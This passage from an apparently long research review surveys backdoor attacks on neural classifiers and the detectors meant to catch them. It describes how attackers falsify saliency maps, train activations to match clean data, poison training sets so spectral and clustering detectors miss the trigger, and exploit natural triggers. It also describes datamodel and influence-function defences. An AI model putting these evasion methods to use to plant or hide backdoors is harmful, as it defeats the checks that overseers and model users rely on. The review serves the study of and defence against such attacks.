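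The SentiNet and Februus results don't cover such triggers. Chou and colleagues list scattered patches as a possible problem for SentiNet. They also found that a large, partly transparent patch could fall below its detection threshold and still work about 90% of the time. Doan and colleagues limited their study of Februus to triggers that someone could physically place in a scene, such as a sticker, a flag on a shirt or a tattoo.

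Triggers without a location are not unusual. The faint wave pattern that evaded spectral signatures covers the whole image, and an attacker can plant it in an ordinary network through poisoned data alone. *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2024) uses a trigger that changes each pixel value by at most one step out of 255, too faint to see. It also alters the network so that the trigger's signal travels from the input to a late layer without passing through the convolutional layers. Grad-CAM computes its heatmap from those convolutional layers, so it would presumably miss the signal even if the trigger were in one place. This attack requires the attacker to supply the altered network.

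*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) describes how attacks in the literature have generally moved from visible triggers to imperceptible ones, and then to attacks that are also inconspicuous in the model's internal features. Researchers are still working on defences against more varied triggers. For example, *Beyond Small Patches* (2026) addresses black-box detection and removal of such triggers.

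### Maps that are false

A saliency map is faithful if the prediction depends on the regions the map highlights. The Grad-CAM formula does not guarantee this because its weights are derivatives. They measure how the score would respond to a slight change in the activations, which can differ from how much those activations contributed to the score.

In *Backdoor Attacks on the DNN Interpretation System*, Fang and Choromanska (2020) trained networks in which a trigger changes the saliency map but not the prediction. They used a popular photo filter as the trigger for a bird classifier, and a moiré pattern (the faint banding that often appears in photographs of screens) for a chest X-ray classifier. When the filter was applied, the bird classifier still recognised the bird, but the saliency map highlighted the edge of the picture.

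For Grad-CAM, the attack worked on 84% to 99.8% of triggered images, depending on the network and on whether the aim was to highlight a chosen region or only to avoid the correct one. More than 90% of the maps for clean images stayed correct. One of the bird classifiers was slightly more accurate on clean images after the attack (82.3%) than before it (81.7%). On triggered images, the network still recognises the bird, which has a definite location, but the map highlights another part of the image, so the map doesn't fail because the trigger covers the whole image.

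This attack would not get a wrong label past SentiNet, because it produces no wrong label. Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2023), in *Disguising Attacks with Explanation-Aware Backdoors*, combined the two. They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers to label any image with a small square on it "automobile", while keeping the saliency map the same as for the image without the square. A dog with the square on it became an automobile, and the heatmap highlighted the dog's head. The square is exactly the kind of small, local trigger that SentiNet and Februus are meant to handle. This is how the two defences performed:

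| | Ordinary backdoor | Backdoor with a disguised map |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between the trigger and SentiNet's suspect region | 0.71 | 0.001–0.009 |
| Accuracy in separating triggered from clean images by SentiNet's two measurements (chance is 50%) | 99.4% | 61–65% |
| Attack success rate after Februus | 6.3% | 99.9–100% |

The disguise barely reduced ordinary accuracy, which stayed between 91% and 92%. The test in the middle row favours the defender, because Noppel and colleagues trained a classifier on labelled examples of both kinds, which a real defender wouldn't have. The classifier's accuracy stayed somewhat above chance, so the disguise may leave a weak trace, although the test used only 80 data points.

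Noppel and colleagues may have succeeded partly because they chose a different target for the heatmap. Doan and colleagues, who had found a large loss in performance, penalised any highlighting at all, so the network had to give the target class a high score with no visible evidence for it. Noppel and colleagues required the network to produce the normal map of the same image, which is full of highlights. This can't be the whole explanation, because Doan and colleagues also tried directing the heatmap away from the trigger, with similar losses. Whatever the reason, the failure of their attack on their own defence was poor evidence that evasion requires a large loss in performance.

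A network can use a square in one corner while its last convolutional layer shows activity over a dog's head. This is possible because each cell in that layer draws on a wide area of the image, so earlier layers can carry information about the square to other cells. An experiment in *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), an earlier version of the same paper, is consistent with this explanation. As training went on, the false map appeared first near the trigger and then spread across the image. When the trigger was noise over the whole image, the false map developed everywhere at once. Networks with this kind of trigger could also produce nearly normal Grad-CAM maps, so an attacker can combine a trigger that has no single location with a false map.

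The problem extends beyond images. The same version of the paper describes a backdoored Android malware detector that classified every malicious app with the trigger as harmless. An analyst who asked for the ten most important features would have seen, almost without exception, the ten harmless ones that the attacker had chosen. The backdoored detector raised more false alarms than the original, with precision falling from 65.9% to 57.4%.

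Defenders can respond by comparing several kinds of map. A network trained to falsify one kind often fails to falsify another, and maps made from raw gradients seem harder to control than Grad-CAM. Fang and Choromanska succeeded on only 44% to 79% of images with raw-gradient maps, and Noppel and colleagues also got their poorest matches with them. But both groups trained networks that falsified three kinds of map at once. Noppel and colleagues argue that an attacker can't know which method the defender will use, and that preparing for all of them would probably take too much computation. Under Kerckhoffs' principle, the choice of method would then be the defender's secret key, which is weak if there are only a few popular methods.

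Adding noise to the input doesn't help much either. When Noppel and colleagues tried it, accuracy on clean images collapsed long before the attack failed. Averaging the maps of many noisy copies weakened the disguise slightly, until they included the averaging in the attacker's training. The disguise also changes the network's weights more than an ordinary backdoor does, which is a more promising clue, but a defender would need the original network to measure the change. *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning* (2024) proposes a defence specifically against these attacks that uses batch normalisation, a step that rescales activations with averages stored during training.

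All these attackers controlled training, so the experiments don't show that a data-only attacker could falsify a map.

### Testing cause and effect

SentiNet tests the region a saliency map highlights by pasting it onto other images and checking whether the model's predictions change. The result depends on how the model responds to the region, not on how the map looks. This guards against one kind of error, the false alarm. If the map highlights something harmless, pasting it changes few predictions and SentiNet doesn't flag it.

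SentiNet's pasting test offers no protection when the saliency map leaves out the trigger, because SentiNet pastes only what the map highlights. In the dog example, it would paste the dog's head onto 100 clean pictures and find that the model does not classify them as automobiles. It would correctly rule out the head as a trigger but miss the actual trigger.

A defender could skip the saliency map and test every region. On a 32-by-32 image, a 4-by-4 window has 841 possible positions. Pasting each one onto 100 clean images would take 84,100 runs of the model to check a single input, and the defender would have to repeat this for other window sizes. Covering each region in turn and watching for a change in the prediction takes only 841 runs, but an attacker might train the model to behave differently when part of an image is missing. *Model-Manipulation Attacks Against Black-Box Explanations*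 (Hegde, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2024) extends this type of attack to explanation methods that use only a model's outputs.

Exhaustive pasting would be harder to defeat because the defender would eventually paste the trigger itself onto a clean image. For a small trigger that works on any image, this tests the very behavior the attacker needs from the backdoor.

The attacker can still choose a trigger that covers the whole image, which can't be cut out and pasted, or one that works only on certain classes. The second kind weakens the test because most of the clean images may belong to other classes. The face-recognition trigger that Doan and colleagues designed for 50 of 170 people worked on 98.0% of images of those people and on at most 17.7% of images of anyone else. If the defender's clean images were spread evenly over all 170 people, pasting this trigger would change at most about 41%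 of the predictions. That might still be enough to stand out, but the percentage could be much lower if the attacker needed the trigger to work for only one or two people.

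## The case that an informed adversary can remove the trace

A backdoor has to produce the attacker's output when the trigger is present, but this requirement doesn't determine what the activations look like. Huang and colleagues' comparison of training with and without labels suggests that the separation that spectral signatures and activation clustering depend on results largely from ordinary training. If so, an attacker who can change the training should be able to remove the separation and keep the backdoor, and an attacker who can change only some of the data might be able to as well. Some triggers may also leave nothing unusual to find, because clean data contains features just like them.

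### Training the activations to match

Tan and Shokri gave the attacker control of training. They started from an ordinary backdoored image classifier and trained it further alongside a second network, called a discriminator, which reads the activations of one layer and guesses whether the input had the trigger. The discriminator learns to guess correctly. The classifier learns to make it guess wrong, without giving up either ordinary accuracy or the backdoor:

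$$\text{classifier's loss} = L(f_\theta(x), y) - \lambda L_D$$

Here $L$ is the usual loss, with the attacker's label treated as correct for images with the trigger. $L_D$ is the discriminator's penalty for wrong guesses, and $\lambda$ is the weight on that penalty. Because of the minus sign, the classifier's loss falls when the discriminator does badly.

An adversary can try to match the whole distribution of activations, which is more ambitious than suppressing the statistic that one detector computes. Suppose that, among the images a network classifies as "dog", the activations of triggered and clean images at one layer have exactly the same distribution. Any score computed from those activations then has the same distribution for both groups, so its AUROC is 0.5. This holds for every possible detector that reads only that layer.

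The adversary has to match triggered images to clean images within the target class. Triggered images can't resemble clean images in general, because clean images belong to many classes and a working backdoor makes the network put nearly all triggered images into one. But spectral signatures and activation clustering examine each class separately, so they don't make that general comparison.

Tan and Shokri tested two types of network on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. The table gives the attack success rate after the defender removed the suspicious examples and retrained.

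| Network and images | Spectral signatures: ordinary backdoor | Spectral signatures: matched activations | Activation clustering: ordinary backdoor | Activation clustering: matched activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.5% | 97.3% | 1.9% | 96.2% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.1% | 97.3% | 1.7% | 76.4% |
| VGG, traffic signs | 0.3% | 90.3% | 1.1% | 74.3% |
| DenseNet, traffic signs | 0.0% | 89.9% | 0.0% | 91.4% |

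Spectral signatures caught slightly more poison than a random selection of the same size would in one case, and less in the other three. With VGG on CIFAR-10, the poisoned images made up 31% of the target class. The method discards 1.5 times that share, or 46.5% of the class, and it caught 53% of the poison. On traffic signs with DenseNet, it discarded 69% of the class and caught only 31.5% of the poison.

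Activation clustering failed less consistently. The adjusted Rand index is 1 when the clusters match the true groups and 0 when they are no better than random. For VGG, the index fell from 0.998 to less than 0.001 on CIFAR-10, but only to 0.64 on traffic signs, where the clusters still separated the poisoned data fairly well. Even on traffic signs, the attack worked 74.3% of the time after retraining. Tan and Shokri had also favored the defender by always discarding the cluster with the larger share of poison.

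An attacker who expects one particular detector can use a narrower penalty. Tan and Shokri showed this with a pruning defence, which deletes the neurons whose average activation differs most between triggered and clean images. They trained the network to shrink the activations of the neurons that carried the backdoor while preserving the signal. Later weights can compensate for the smaller activations. For example, an activation of 0.01 multiplied by a weight of 100 has the same effect as an activation of 1 multiplied by a weight of 1. On traffic signs, the defence then deleted useful neurons first. Ordinary accuracy fell sharply, and the attack success rate rose.

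The general method worked less well against pruning. It needed more than thirty times as much training as it had against the other two defences, and pruning could still remove the backdoor completely, but by then the network's accuracy on ordinary inputs had dropped to 20%, on a task where guessing gives 10%.

Tan and Shokri's experiment is weak evidence about cleaning a training set, though much better evidence about inspecting a model that someone else has trained. Their defender read the activations of the attacker's network instead of training a new network on the suspect data. The poisoned images were ordinary ones with a white square in the corner, so a defender who trained a new network on them would have gotten the results in the table's "ordinary backdoor" columns, where both methods worked.

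The match also covers only one layer. The white square is in the pixels, so at least the earliest layers must represent triggered images differently, and the network must use that difference to assign them to the target class. A defender could examine an earlier layer, but the trigger is harder to distinguish there from other variation between images. Chen and colleagues did little better than guessing when they clustered raw pixels.

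An attacker can respond by constraining several layers at once. *DEFEAT*, by Zhao, Chen and colleagues, uses a faint noise pattern as the trigger and attaches small classifiers to some of the later layers. Training penalises the network when these classifiers give different outputs for the same image with and without the pattern. With a ResNet-34 network on CIFAR-10, the attack worked 99.98% of the time, and accuracy on images without the trigger was 92.25%, against 92.33% for a clean network. On ten classes from the ImageNet photo collection, the attack reduced accuracy by about two percentage points.

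One defence that Zhao and colleagues tested retrains the suspect network so that its intermediate layers behave like those of a cleaned-up copy. On the ImageNet classes, this cut the success rate of five other attacks to 36% or less but left theirs at 80%. They did not test spectral signatures or activation clustering, so their work shows that an attacker can easily constrain several layers, but not that doing so defeats a detector that reads all of them.

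### Hiding the trace with poisoned data alone

A data-only attacker can't add a term to the victim's loss, but Qi and colleagues achieved part of the same effect by choosing what the victim trains on. Their design works against both causes they suggested for the separation, the overwhelming trigger signal and the separate shortcut.

The adversary also puts the trigger on some additional training images but leaves their labels correct. For example, one horse with the trigger is labeled "dog", and another is labeled "horse". If the trigger always determined the network's output, the network would get the second horse wrong. Only the rest of the picture distinguishes the two horses, so to fit both labels, the network has to represent triggered images by a mixture of the trigger and their ordinary features. This brings the poisoned examples closer to the clean ones.

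The correctly labelled images also weaken the backdoor, because the network learns from them that the trigger doesn't always mean "dog". To compensate, Qi and colleagues put weakened versions of the trigger in the training data and used a stronger version for the attack. They also varied the weakened versions from image to image so that the poisoned examples wouldn't form a tidy cluster.

They tested two variants on CIFAR-10 with a small network, ResNet-20. One variant blends a faint picture into the whole image, and the other uses small patches. For comparison they ran six existing attacks. Every attack had 150 poisoned examples in the target class, or about 3% of it. This is how much of the poison each detector removed:

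| Detector | Six ordinary attacks | Blended variant | Patch variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 53.8–98.0% | 13.3% | 10.0% |
| Activation clustering | 0–100% | 0% | 0% |
| SCAn | 0–100% | 0% | 0% |
| SPECTRE | 96.4–100% | 6.9% | 0% |

After cleaning and retraining, the blended variant still worked 62.0% to 78.2% of the time, depending on the detector, and the patch variant 93.1% to 97.5%. Before cleaning, ordinary accuracy was 91.6% for the blended variant and 91.5% for the patch variant, compared with 92.0% for a network trained on clean data.

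SPECTRE's results matter most, because it was the only detector that had caught nearly all the poison from every ordinary attack. The zeros for activation clustering are much weaker evidence, because it also removed none of the poison from two ordinary attacks that weren't designed to evade it, one with a blended picture and one with a trigger that varies from image to image. SCAn also missed the blended attack. When Qi and colleagues doubled the number of poisoned examples, activation clustering caught 85.3% of the poison from the blended attack but still none from the other.

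The results for spectral signatures suggest that the trace had weakened but not disappeared. The method discarded 225 images from each class and caught 13.3% and 10.0% of the poison. These rates are low, but discarding 225 images from the target class at random would have caught only about 4%.

Qi and colleagues tested whether the correctly labelled images hid the poison by leaving them out and keeping the same triggers. SPECTRE then removed 94.7% of the poison in the patch variant and 67.3% in the blended one. Using less poison was no substitute for these images, since SPECTRE still removed 84.0% of the poisoned examples when they cut the ordinary blended attack to 50.

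Hiding the poison this way can weaken the backdoor. As Qi and colleagues added more correctly labelled images to the blended variant, the share of poison that SPECTRE removed fell from 67.3% to zero, but the attack success rate before any defence also fell, from 89.0% to 56.5%. The version in the table is a compromise, with a success rate of 76.5%. The patch variant reached 97.5%, so the loss isn't inevitable, but its success rate dropped to about 63% on traffic signs and with a VGG-16 network.

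The detectors began to find the poison again when the number of poisoned examples rose to about 1,000. Qi and colleagues explain that the trigger becomes so common that the network inevitably learns a strong signal for it, despite the correctly labelled images.

Results on other networks and datasets were mixed. With VGG-16, spectral signatures removed more than half of the poison in both variants, while the other three detectors removed none. On traffic signs, spectral signatures removed 43.0% of the poison in the blended variant and 74.4% in the patch variant. SPECTRE removed none from either, but it also removed none from three of the four ordinary attacks, so its failure can't be attributed to the new design.

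Even on CIFAR-10, part of the trace survived. Qi and colleagues used their knowledge of which examples were poisoned to find the flat boundary that best separated poisoned from clean examples in the activations. The two groups lay much closer together than in ordinary attacks, but they still differed. A defender could not draw this boundary without already knowing which examples were poisoned, but the remaining difference means that a better detector would have something to find. Qi and colleagues say that attackers who control training had already made the groups completely indistinguishable, and they left open whether attackers could do this with poisoned data alone.

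Other kinds of defence could also catch an attack that these four detectors missed. Neural Cleanse reconstructs possible triggers from the finished model and then trains the model to ignore them. It cut the patch variant's success rate to 2.2%, but the blended variant's rate was still 72.4%. STRIP, which screens inputs while a model is in use, caught 99% of the patch variant's triggered inputs at a false-alarm rate of 10%. The attacker could get past STRIP by using a weaker trigger, but the attack then worked much less often. When STRIP caught only 5.3% of the triggered inputs, the attack succeeded just 25.6% of the time.

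So an attacker who knows the detector and can only poison the training data can evade a whole family of detectors, at least on small images with a moderate amount of poison. This doesn't show that the attacker can evade a defender who combines detectors from different families.

### Triggers that are natural features

Tan and Shokri, like Qi and colleagues, tried to make something unusual look ordinary, whereas Khaddaj and colleagues argue that a trigger can be ordinary from the start. They generated images of hats and pasted them onto cats in ImageNet's training data. The resulting pictures are fairly realistic, and their "cat" labels are still correct. A network trained on them is more likely to predict "cat" when someone adds a hat to a picture of something else.

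An attacker may not need to alter the training data, because some features that nobody planted already work like triggers. Adding a small tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball", and adding antlers to a CIFAR-10 image makes "deer" more likely.

Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can distinguish a trigger from a natural feature. Suppose two photo collections are identical, but the cats in one wear hats because their owners dressed them up, while an attacker added the hats in the other. A detector that receives only the photos and labels has to give the same answer for both, so it must be wrong about one. They argue from examples and don't prove a theorem, unlike the researchers who have built backdoors from cryptography, but the argument about identical collections is hard to dispute.

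Every detector must therefore assume something, and an informed adversary can look for a way to violate the assumption. Khaddaj and colleagues go through the main candidates:

- Some detectors assume latent separability, which Qi and colleagues' poisoned data violates.
- Others assume that the trigger is small or has some other simple structure. A hat doesn't fit.
- One defence assumes that training on poisoned examples doesn't help the model with clean ones. An attacker who leaves the labels correct can violate this, since a cat in a hat is still a useful picture of a cat.
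- Defences with guarantees assume that a model can do well using only features that appear in more examples than the attacker can alter. Real datasets contain many rare features that matter for accuracy, so these defences can guarantee protection only against small amounts of poison.

Violating an assumption doesn't always defeat the detector in practice. Khaddaj and colleagues tested the defence in the third item against four attacks with correct labels. Without the defence, a network's accuracy on images with the trigger was between 42% and 76%. The defence raised accuracy to about 86% for two attacks, practically the same as on clean images, and to 82% and 71% for the other two. Nobody had designed those attacks against this defence, so an informed adversary might do better.

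### How detectors handle natural triggers

Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, measured the effects of using everyday objects as triggers. They searched public photo collections for objects, such as jeans, wheels and chairs, that often appear alongside many different things. If the trigger is jeans, the attacker takes existing photos in which jeans appear with a guitar or a motorcycle and relabels them as the target class, without editing the images.

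Across six such datasets, activation clustering found an average of 9.7% of the poisoned photos, and STRIP found 4.0%. Neural Cleanse identified the target class in 16% of the models. Spectral signatures found 65.0% of the poisoned photos, but removing the flagged photos and retraining reduced the attack's success by only 4% on average. Poisoned photos made up about a fifth of the training data, so the third that the method missed was presumably still enough for the attack to work.

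These were not very good backdoors, however. On one of the two photo collections, the trigger worked 68% of the time, and ordinary accuracy fell from 79% to 72%. A buyer who knew what accuracy to expect might notice the drop. The labels were also wrong, so a person who looked through the photos could spot a mislabeled motorcycle. The hats avoid this problem because their labels are correct. Natural triggers can clearly defeat these detectors, but Wenger and colleagues didn't show that an attacker can have a natural trigger, a reliable backdoor and normal accuracy at once.

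False alarms matter as much as missed backdoors. If natural features work like triggers, a detector that looks for triggers should flag clean models, and some detectors often do. In *EX-RAY*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) ran scanners on models from TrojAI, a competition in which the US intelligence research agency IARPA asks entrants to tell backdoored models from clean ones. The scanners try to reconstruct a trigger from a finished model and raise an alarm if a small enough pattern works. Of the 552 clean models in one round, a scanner called ABS wrongly flagged 218 when it looked for patches and 293 when it looked for photo filters. Another scanner, Neural Cleanse, wrongly flagged 332.

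Many of these alarms have an innocent explanation. In one clean model, two classes of traffic sign were both blue octagons and differed only in a small symbol at the centre. ABS found a pattern resembling the second sign's symbol, which made the model classify the first sign as the second, as a working classifier ought to. A patch 25 pixels wide with the eyes and beak of a junco, a small songbird, made a clean ImageNet model classify 78% of hummingbirds as juncos.

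A stricter limit on the size of the pattern would reduce the false alarms but make ABS miss real backdoors. The patch triggers in that round ranged from 85 to 3,200 pixels. When Liu and colleagues let ABS look for patterns of up to 3,200 pixels, it flagged more than 400 of the 552 clean models.

These scanners don't look for clusters in the activations of a training set, so their false-alarm rates don't apply to activation clustering or related methods. Qi and colleagues found that on unpoisoned CIFAR-10, activation clustering and SCAn removed no images and SPECTRE removed 1.5%. Those are good results, but activation clustering and SCAn were also the detectors that had missed some ordinary attacks entirely.

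Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, searched for natural triggers in 56 models downloaded from the internet. For each model, they optimised a pattern of each trigger type that attackers had used in earlier work. They found at least one working trigger in every model and 315 in total, while the best existing scanner found 65. In 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers, the patches worked 88% of the time on average and never less than 75%. In one ImageNet classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture changed the answer to the target class for 94% of the 50,000 test images. In a model that judges film reviews, adding the word "tomatoes" flipped 90% of the test reviews, presumably because of the website Rotten Tomatoes.

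Not every type of trigger has a natural counterpart. Patterns that slightly warp the image worked only 31.5% of the time. Combining half of an image with half of an image from another class worked almost every time, which Tao and colleagues admit is unsurprising. That hardly seems like a backdoor, and counting it inflates the total.

Their evidence on what causes natural triggers fits Khaddaj and colleagues' view that these triggers are features of the data. Triggers optimised for three CIFAR-10 classifiers mostly worked more than 70% of the time on classifiers with different designs. They would probably not transfer so well if they came from the quirks of a single network.

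### Telling planted triggers from natural ones

The two identical photo collections show that a detector can't always determine where a feature came from. But a defender often mainly needs to know what the feature does. A patch that makes a model classify almost any picture as the target class is a weakness whether or not someone planted it, and the defender can try to remove that weakness without knowing its origin. Tao and colleagues report that retraining models against the patterns they had found removed these weaknesses and lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points.

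A trigger's origin does matter to someone deciding whether to trust a supplier. If every clean model contains some pattern that works like a trigger, finding such a pattern is hardly evidence of an attack. Anyone investigating a model for sabotage from its behaviour alone would face the same problem.

The thought experiment also gives the defender very little information, because the detector sees only the photos and labels, and these are identical in the two collections. Most real attacks are very different from that case. Honest photographers and labellers would not produce many pictures of a horse with a red square on it and the label "dog", so a defender who assumes only that labels usually match the pictures would have reason to suspect them. A trusted set or a record of where each image came from would give the defender more information. To benefit from the argument, an attacker has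 to choose a trigger that could plausibly occur in honest data, which limits the choice of trigger and perhaps the strength of the backdoor.

EX-RAY, Liu and colleagues' own method, relies on the reasonable assumption that a natural trigger consists of features that already distinguish the two classes, while a planted one usually doesn't. When a scanner reports a pattern that turns class A into class B, EX-RAY first looks for the smallest set of neurons whose activations account for the difference between the classes. Swapping these activations between images of A and B should swap the model's answers. EX-RAY then looks for a second such set using images of A with and without the pattern. If the two sets largely coincide, as they did for the blue octagons, EX-RAY classifies the trigger as natural.

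Across the competition datasets and some ImageNet models, this removed 78% to 100% of ABS's false alarms but also dismissed up to 30% of the backdoors ABS had found. For patches in the round with 552 clean models, false alarms fell from 218 to 19, and correct detections fell from 254 to 198 out of a possible 276.

Liu and colleagues also tried standard attribution methods, which pick out the neurons that matter most for a prediction. One of these, DeepLIFT, left even fewer false alarms (11) but kept only 152 of the correct detections. Liu and colleagues explain that attribution methods find what is important for one class, whereas the defender needs to find what distinguishes two classes. The internal evidence was useful in both cases, but the defender had to make the right comparison.

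One of EX-RAY's mistakes shows how an informed adversary might evade it. In one model, the two classes were signs with red and white borders, and the planted trigger was a red polygon. The trigger's features overlapped with those that separated the classes, so EX-RAY misclassified the backdoor as natural. The competition's organisers presumably did not intend this overlap, but an attacker who knew the method could choose a trigger that resembles a natural difference between the classes.

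An attacker can remove the trace because a backdoor can work even if its trigger looks like a natural feature. The trigger must still have a large effect on the model's answers, which is why Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming that it is the strongest feature in the training data. An attacker who violated that assumption would be using a weaker trigger than one already available in the data.

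## The case for tracing behaviour to the examples it depends on

A backdoor exists only if the poisoned examples change how the trained model behaves. An attacker can make triggered images look normal in the activations and in the saliency map, but the model still responds to the trigger only because of the poisoned examples. Khaddaj and colleagues built a detector that measures this dependence by training many networks on different parts of the data. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) introduces a detector for models that are already trained. It tests whether an output depends on the model's weights in the same way as outputs the defender trusts. Both detectors come closer than the earlier ones to measuring something a backdoor needs in order to work.

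### Feature strength

Khaddaj and colleagues define a feature as a yes-or-no property of an input, such as containing cat ears or a red square. To find out how strong a feature is, take an example that has it, train networks on random subsets of the data that leave this example out, and see how the networks treat it as the number of other training examples with the feature increases:

$$g_\phi(k) = \text{average margin on examples with feature } \phi \text{ when } k \text{ training examples have it}$$

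$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

The margin is the network's raw score for the example's label minus its highest score for any other label. A poisoned example has the attacker's label, so a large margin means the backdoor works. The strength $s_\phi(k)$ is the difference that one more example makes. Adding a photo of a rare dog breed to the training set helps a lot with other photos of that breed, while adding another photo with grass hardly matters.

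A working backdoor must have nonzero strength somewhere. With no poisoned examples, the red square has no effect and the margin is low, but the margin is high with all $p$ of them. Somewhere in between, one more poisoned example must raise the margin by at least the average amount, $(g_\phi(p) - g_\phi(0))/p$. This follows from the attack's success, regardless of the activations.

The detector relies on the stronger assumption that the trigger is the strongest feature among those with the same number of examples. This must hold at the point on the curve where the training subset contains a fixed fraction of the poisoned examples.

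### Finding the poison with datamodels

A defender who knew the feature could measure its strength directly, but the feature is what the defender is trying to find. Datamodels make it possible to estimate the strength of every feature at once. A datamodel predicts the margin on one example $z$ from the list of examples in the training subset $S'$, by adding up one weight for each:

$$\text{margin on } z \approx \sum_{i \in S'} w_{z,i}$$

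The weight $w_{z,i}$ estimates how much training on example $i$ helps with example $z$. To find the weights, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 networks on random halves of the data, recorded their margins on every example, and fitted the sum to those margins by regression.

The strength of a feature is then approximately the average weight between examples that have it, minus the average weight from examples that don't have it to examples that do. The subtraction is needed because the subsets have a fixed size, so each additional example with the feature replaces one without it.

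Now put all the weights in a square table $W$, with a row for each training example and a column for each example it affects. If a group of examples shares a strong feature, the numbers where their rows and columns cross will be large. With 50,000 images and 750 poisoned ones, the defender is looking for the 750 images whose 750-by-750 block has the largest sum:

$$\max_{v} \; v^\top \Big( W - \mathrm{diag}\big(\tfrac{p}{n}\mathbf{1}^\top W\big) \Big) v$$

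Here $v$ is a list of ones and zeros that selects $p$ of the $n$ examples. The subtracted term is what a random group of $p$ examples would contribute. This is a maximum-sum submatrix problem. Khaddaj and colleagues prove that the poisoned examples are its only solution if the trigger is stronger than every other feature by a large enough margin. The required margin depends on the datamodels' error and the number of poisoned examples.

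Solving the problem exactly is impractical because it is NP-hard, the defender doesn't know $p$, and a commercial solver took several days on a simplified version. Khaddaj and colleagues instead start with a random group and keep swapping examples in and out as long as the sum increases. They do this 1,000 times for each of ten group sizes, from 10 to 5,120, and score each example by how often it ends up in the final group, giving more weight to small groups. The defender removes the highest-scoring 10% of examples and retrains.

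They tested this in eight settings on CIFAR-10, four with wrong labels and four with correct labels. The table shows the attack success rate after each defence. Inverse self-paced learning is the defence mentioned earlier that assumes training on poisoned examples doesn't help with clean ones.

| Attack | Poisoned share | No defence | Spectral signatures | Inverse self-paced learning | Datamodels |
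|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 1.5% | 87.9% | 73.8% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Wrong labels | 5% | 96.4% | 95.4% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Wrong labels, another trigger | 1.5% | 50.5% | 10.4% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Wrong labels, another trigger | 5% | 99.2% | 95.9% | 0.8% | 2.3% |
| Correct labels, distorted images | 1.5% | 15.7% | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Correct labels, distorted images | 5% | 58.6% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
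| Correct labels, undistorted images | 5% | 26.1% | 9.2% | 9.9% | 3.6% |
| Correct labels, undistorted images | 10% | 50.6% | 24.7% | 26.1% | 3.4% |

The datamodel method worked in every setting, but it did slightly worse than inverse self-paced learning in the first six. It also reduced ordinary accuracy by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points, while inverse self-paced learning reduced it by less than one point. The datamodel method did better in the last two settings, where the labels are correct and the images otherwise unaltered, so training on those images probably does help with clean ones.

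### When the strongest feature has no strength

The second row of the table does not show an initial failure. Khaddaj and colleagues first checked their assumption by calculating the trigger's strength using their knowledge of which examples were poisoned. In seven settings, this separated poisoned from clean examples with an AUROC of 0.97 or more. In the eighth, which had 5% poison, the AUROC was 0.61.

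The trigger had almost no strength in that case, even though the backdoor worked 96.4% of the time. A random half of the training set contained about 1,250 poisoned images, which was evidently more than enough to teach the network the backdoor, so adding one more made no difference. Training on random subsets of 30% instead, with about 750 poisoned images in each, raised the AUROC to 0.99.

This shows how an attacker who knows the detector but can only change the training data might evade it. For the backdoor to work, the margin must rise somewhere between zero and $p$ poisoned examples, but the detector measures the slope at a single point. An attacker who plants more poison than necessary could make the curve flat at that point. The defender could respond with smaller subsets, but Khaddaj and colleagues diagnosed the problem by looking at the poison they had planted. A real defender couldn't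 do that, and would have to try several subset sizes, training another large batch of networks for each.

Nobody designed the eight attacks to evade this detector. Khaddaj and colleagues also didn't test Qi and colleagues' poisoned data, which includes correctly labelled images with the trigger. Those images might reduce the trigger's strength.

Training 100,000 small networks took about a day on 16 GPUs, at roughly 40 seconds per network. This is practical for CIFAR-10 but not for a large language model, which even its developer would not retrain just to check one example.

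### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate the effect of a training example without retraining. The influence of a training example $z$ on the loss for another example $z'$ is

$$I(z, z') = -\nabla L(z')^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$$

The gradient $\nabla L(z)$ lists how the loss on $z$ would change if each of the model's weights increased slightly. $H$ is the Hessian, a table of how the training loss curves around the trained weights. Giving $z$ more importance in training would push the weights in the direction that reduces its loss, and $H^{-1}$ converts this push into a movement of the weights. They move far in directions where the training loss is flat and hardly at all where it rises steeply. Multiplying the movement by $\nabla L(z')$ gives the resulting change in the loss on $z'$.

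The formula assumes that training has reached the bottom of a smooth, bowl-shaped loss, which isn't true of neural networks. For a large network, $H$ is also far too big to compute and has no inverse, so researchers use approximations.

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, found that the usual estimates also rank an example as unimportant when the network already predicts it confidently, because its gradient is small. This happens even if the network learned a backdoor from that example. They corrected the problem by dividing out the size of the gradients. Their detector finds inputs whose prediction depends on unusually many highly influential training examples, then removes those examples.

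One test used a speech recogniser in which a burst of noise made the model mistake each spoken digit for the next one. Starting from a single triggered recording, the method removed 98.4% of the poisoned recordings and 0.07% of the clean ones. After retraining, the attack success rate over all triggered recordings fell from 100% to 4.7%.

Hammoudeh and Lowd also tested informed attackers, which few researchers in this area have done. One attacker planted a backdoor in an image classifier and chose which images to poison so that the poisoned images would seem uninfluential. The detector's ranking of poisoned examples still scored 0.93 out of 1, about 7% lower than without the evasion.

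A more capable attacker tried to make the network misclassify one particular image without using a trigger. The attacker optimised the poisoned images both to cause this error and to have low influence. The ranking score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68, and on average the targeted image was still close to the top of the list of suspects. The attack's success rate fell from 77.9% to 64.3%, but Hammoudeh and Lowd attribute this to using fewer poisoned images and a rougher optimisation to save memory, so the drop doesn't measure how much hiding weakens the attack.

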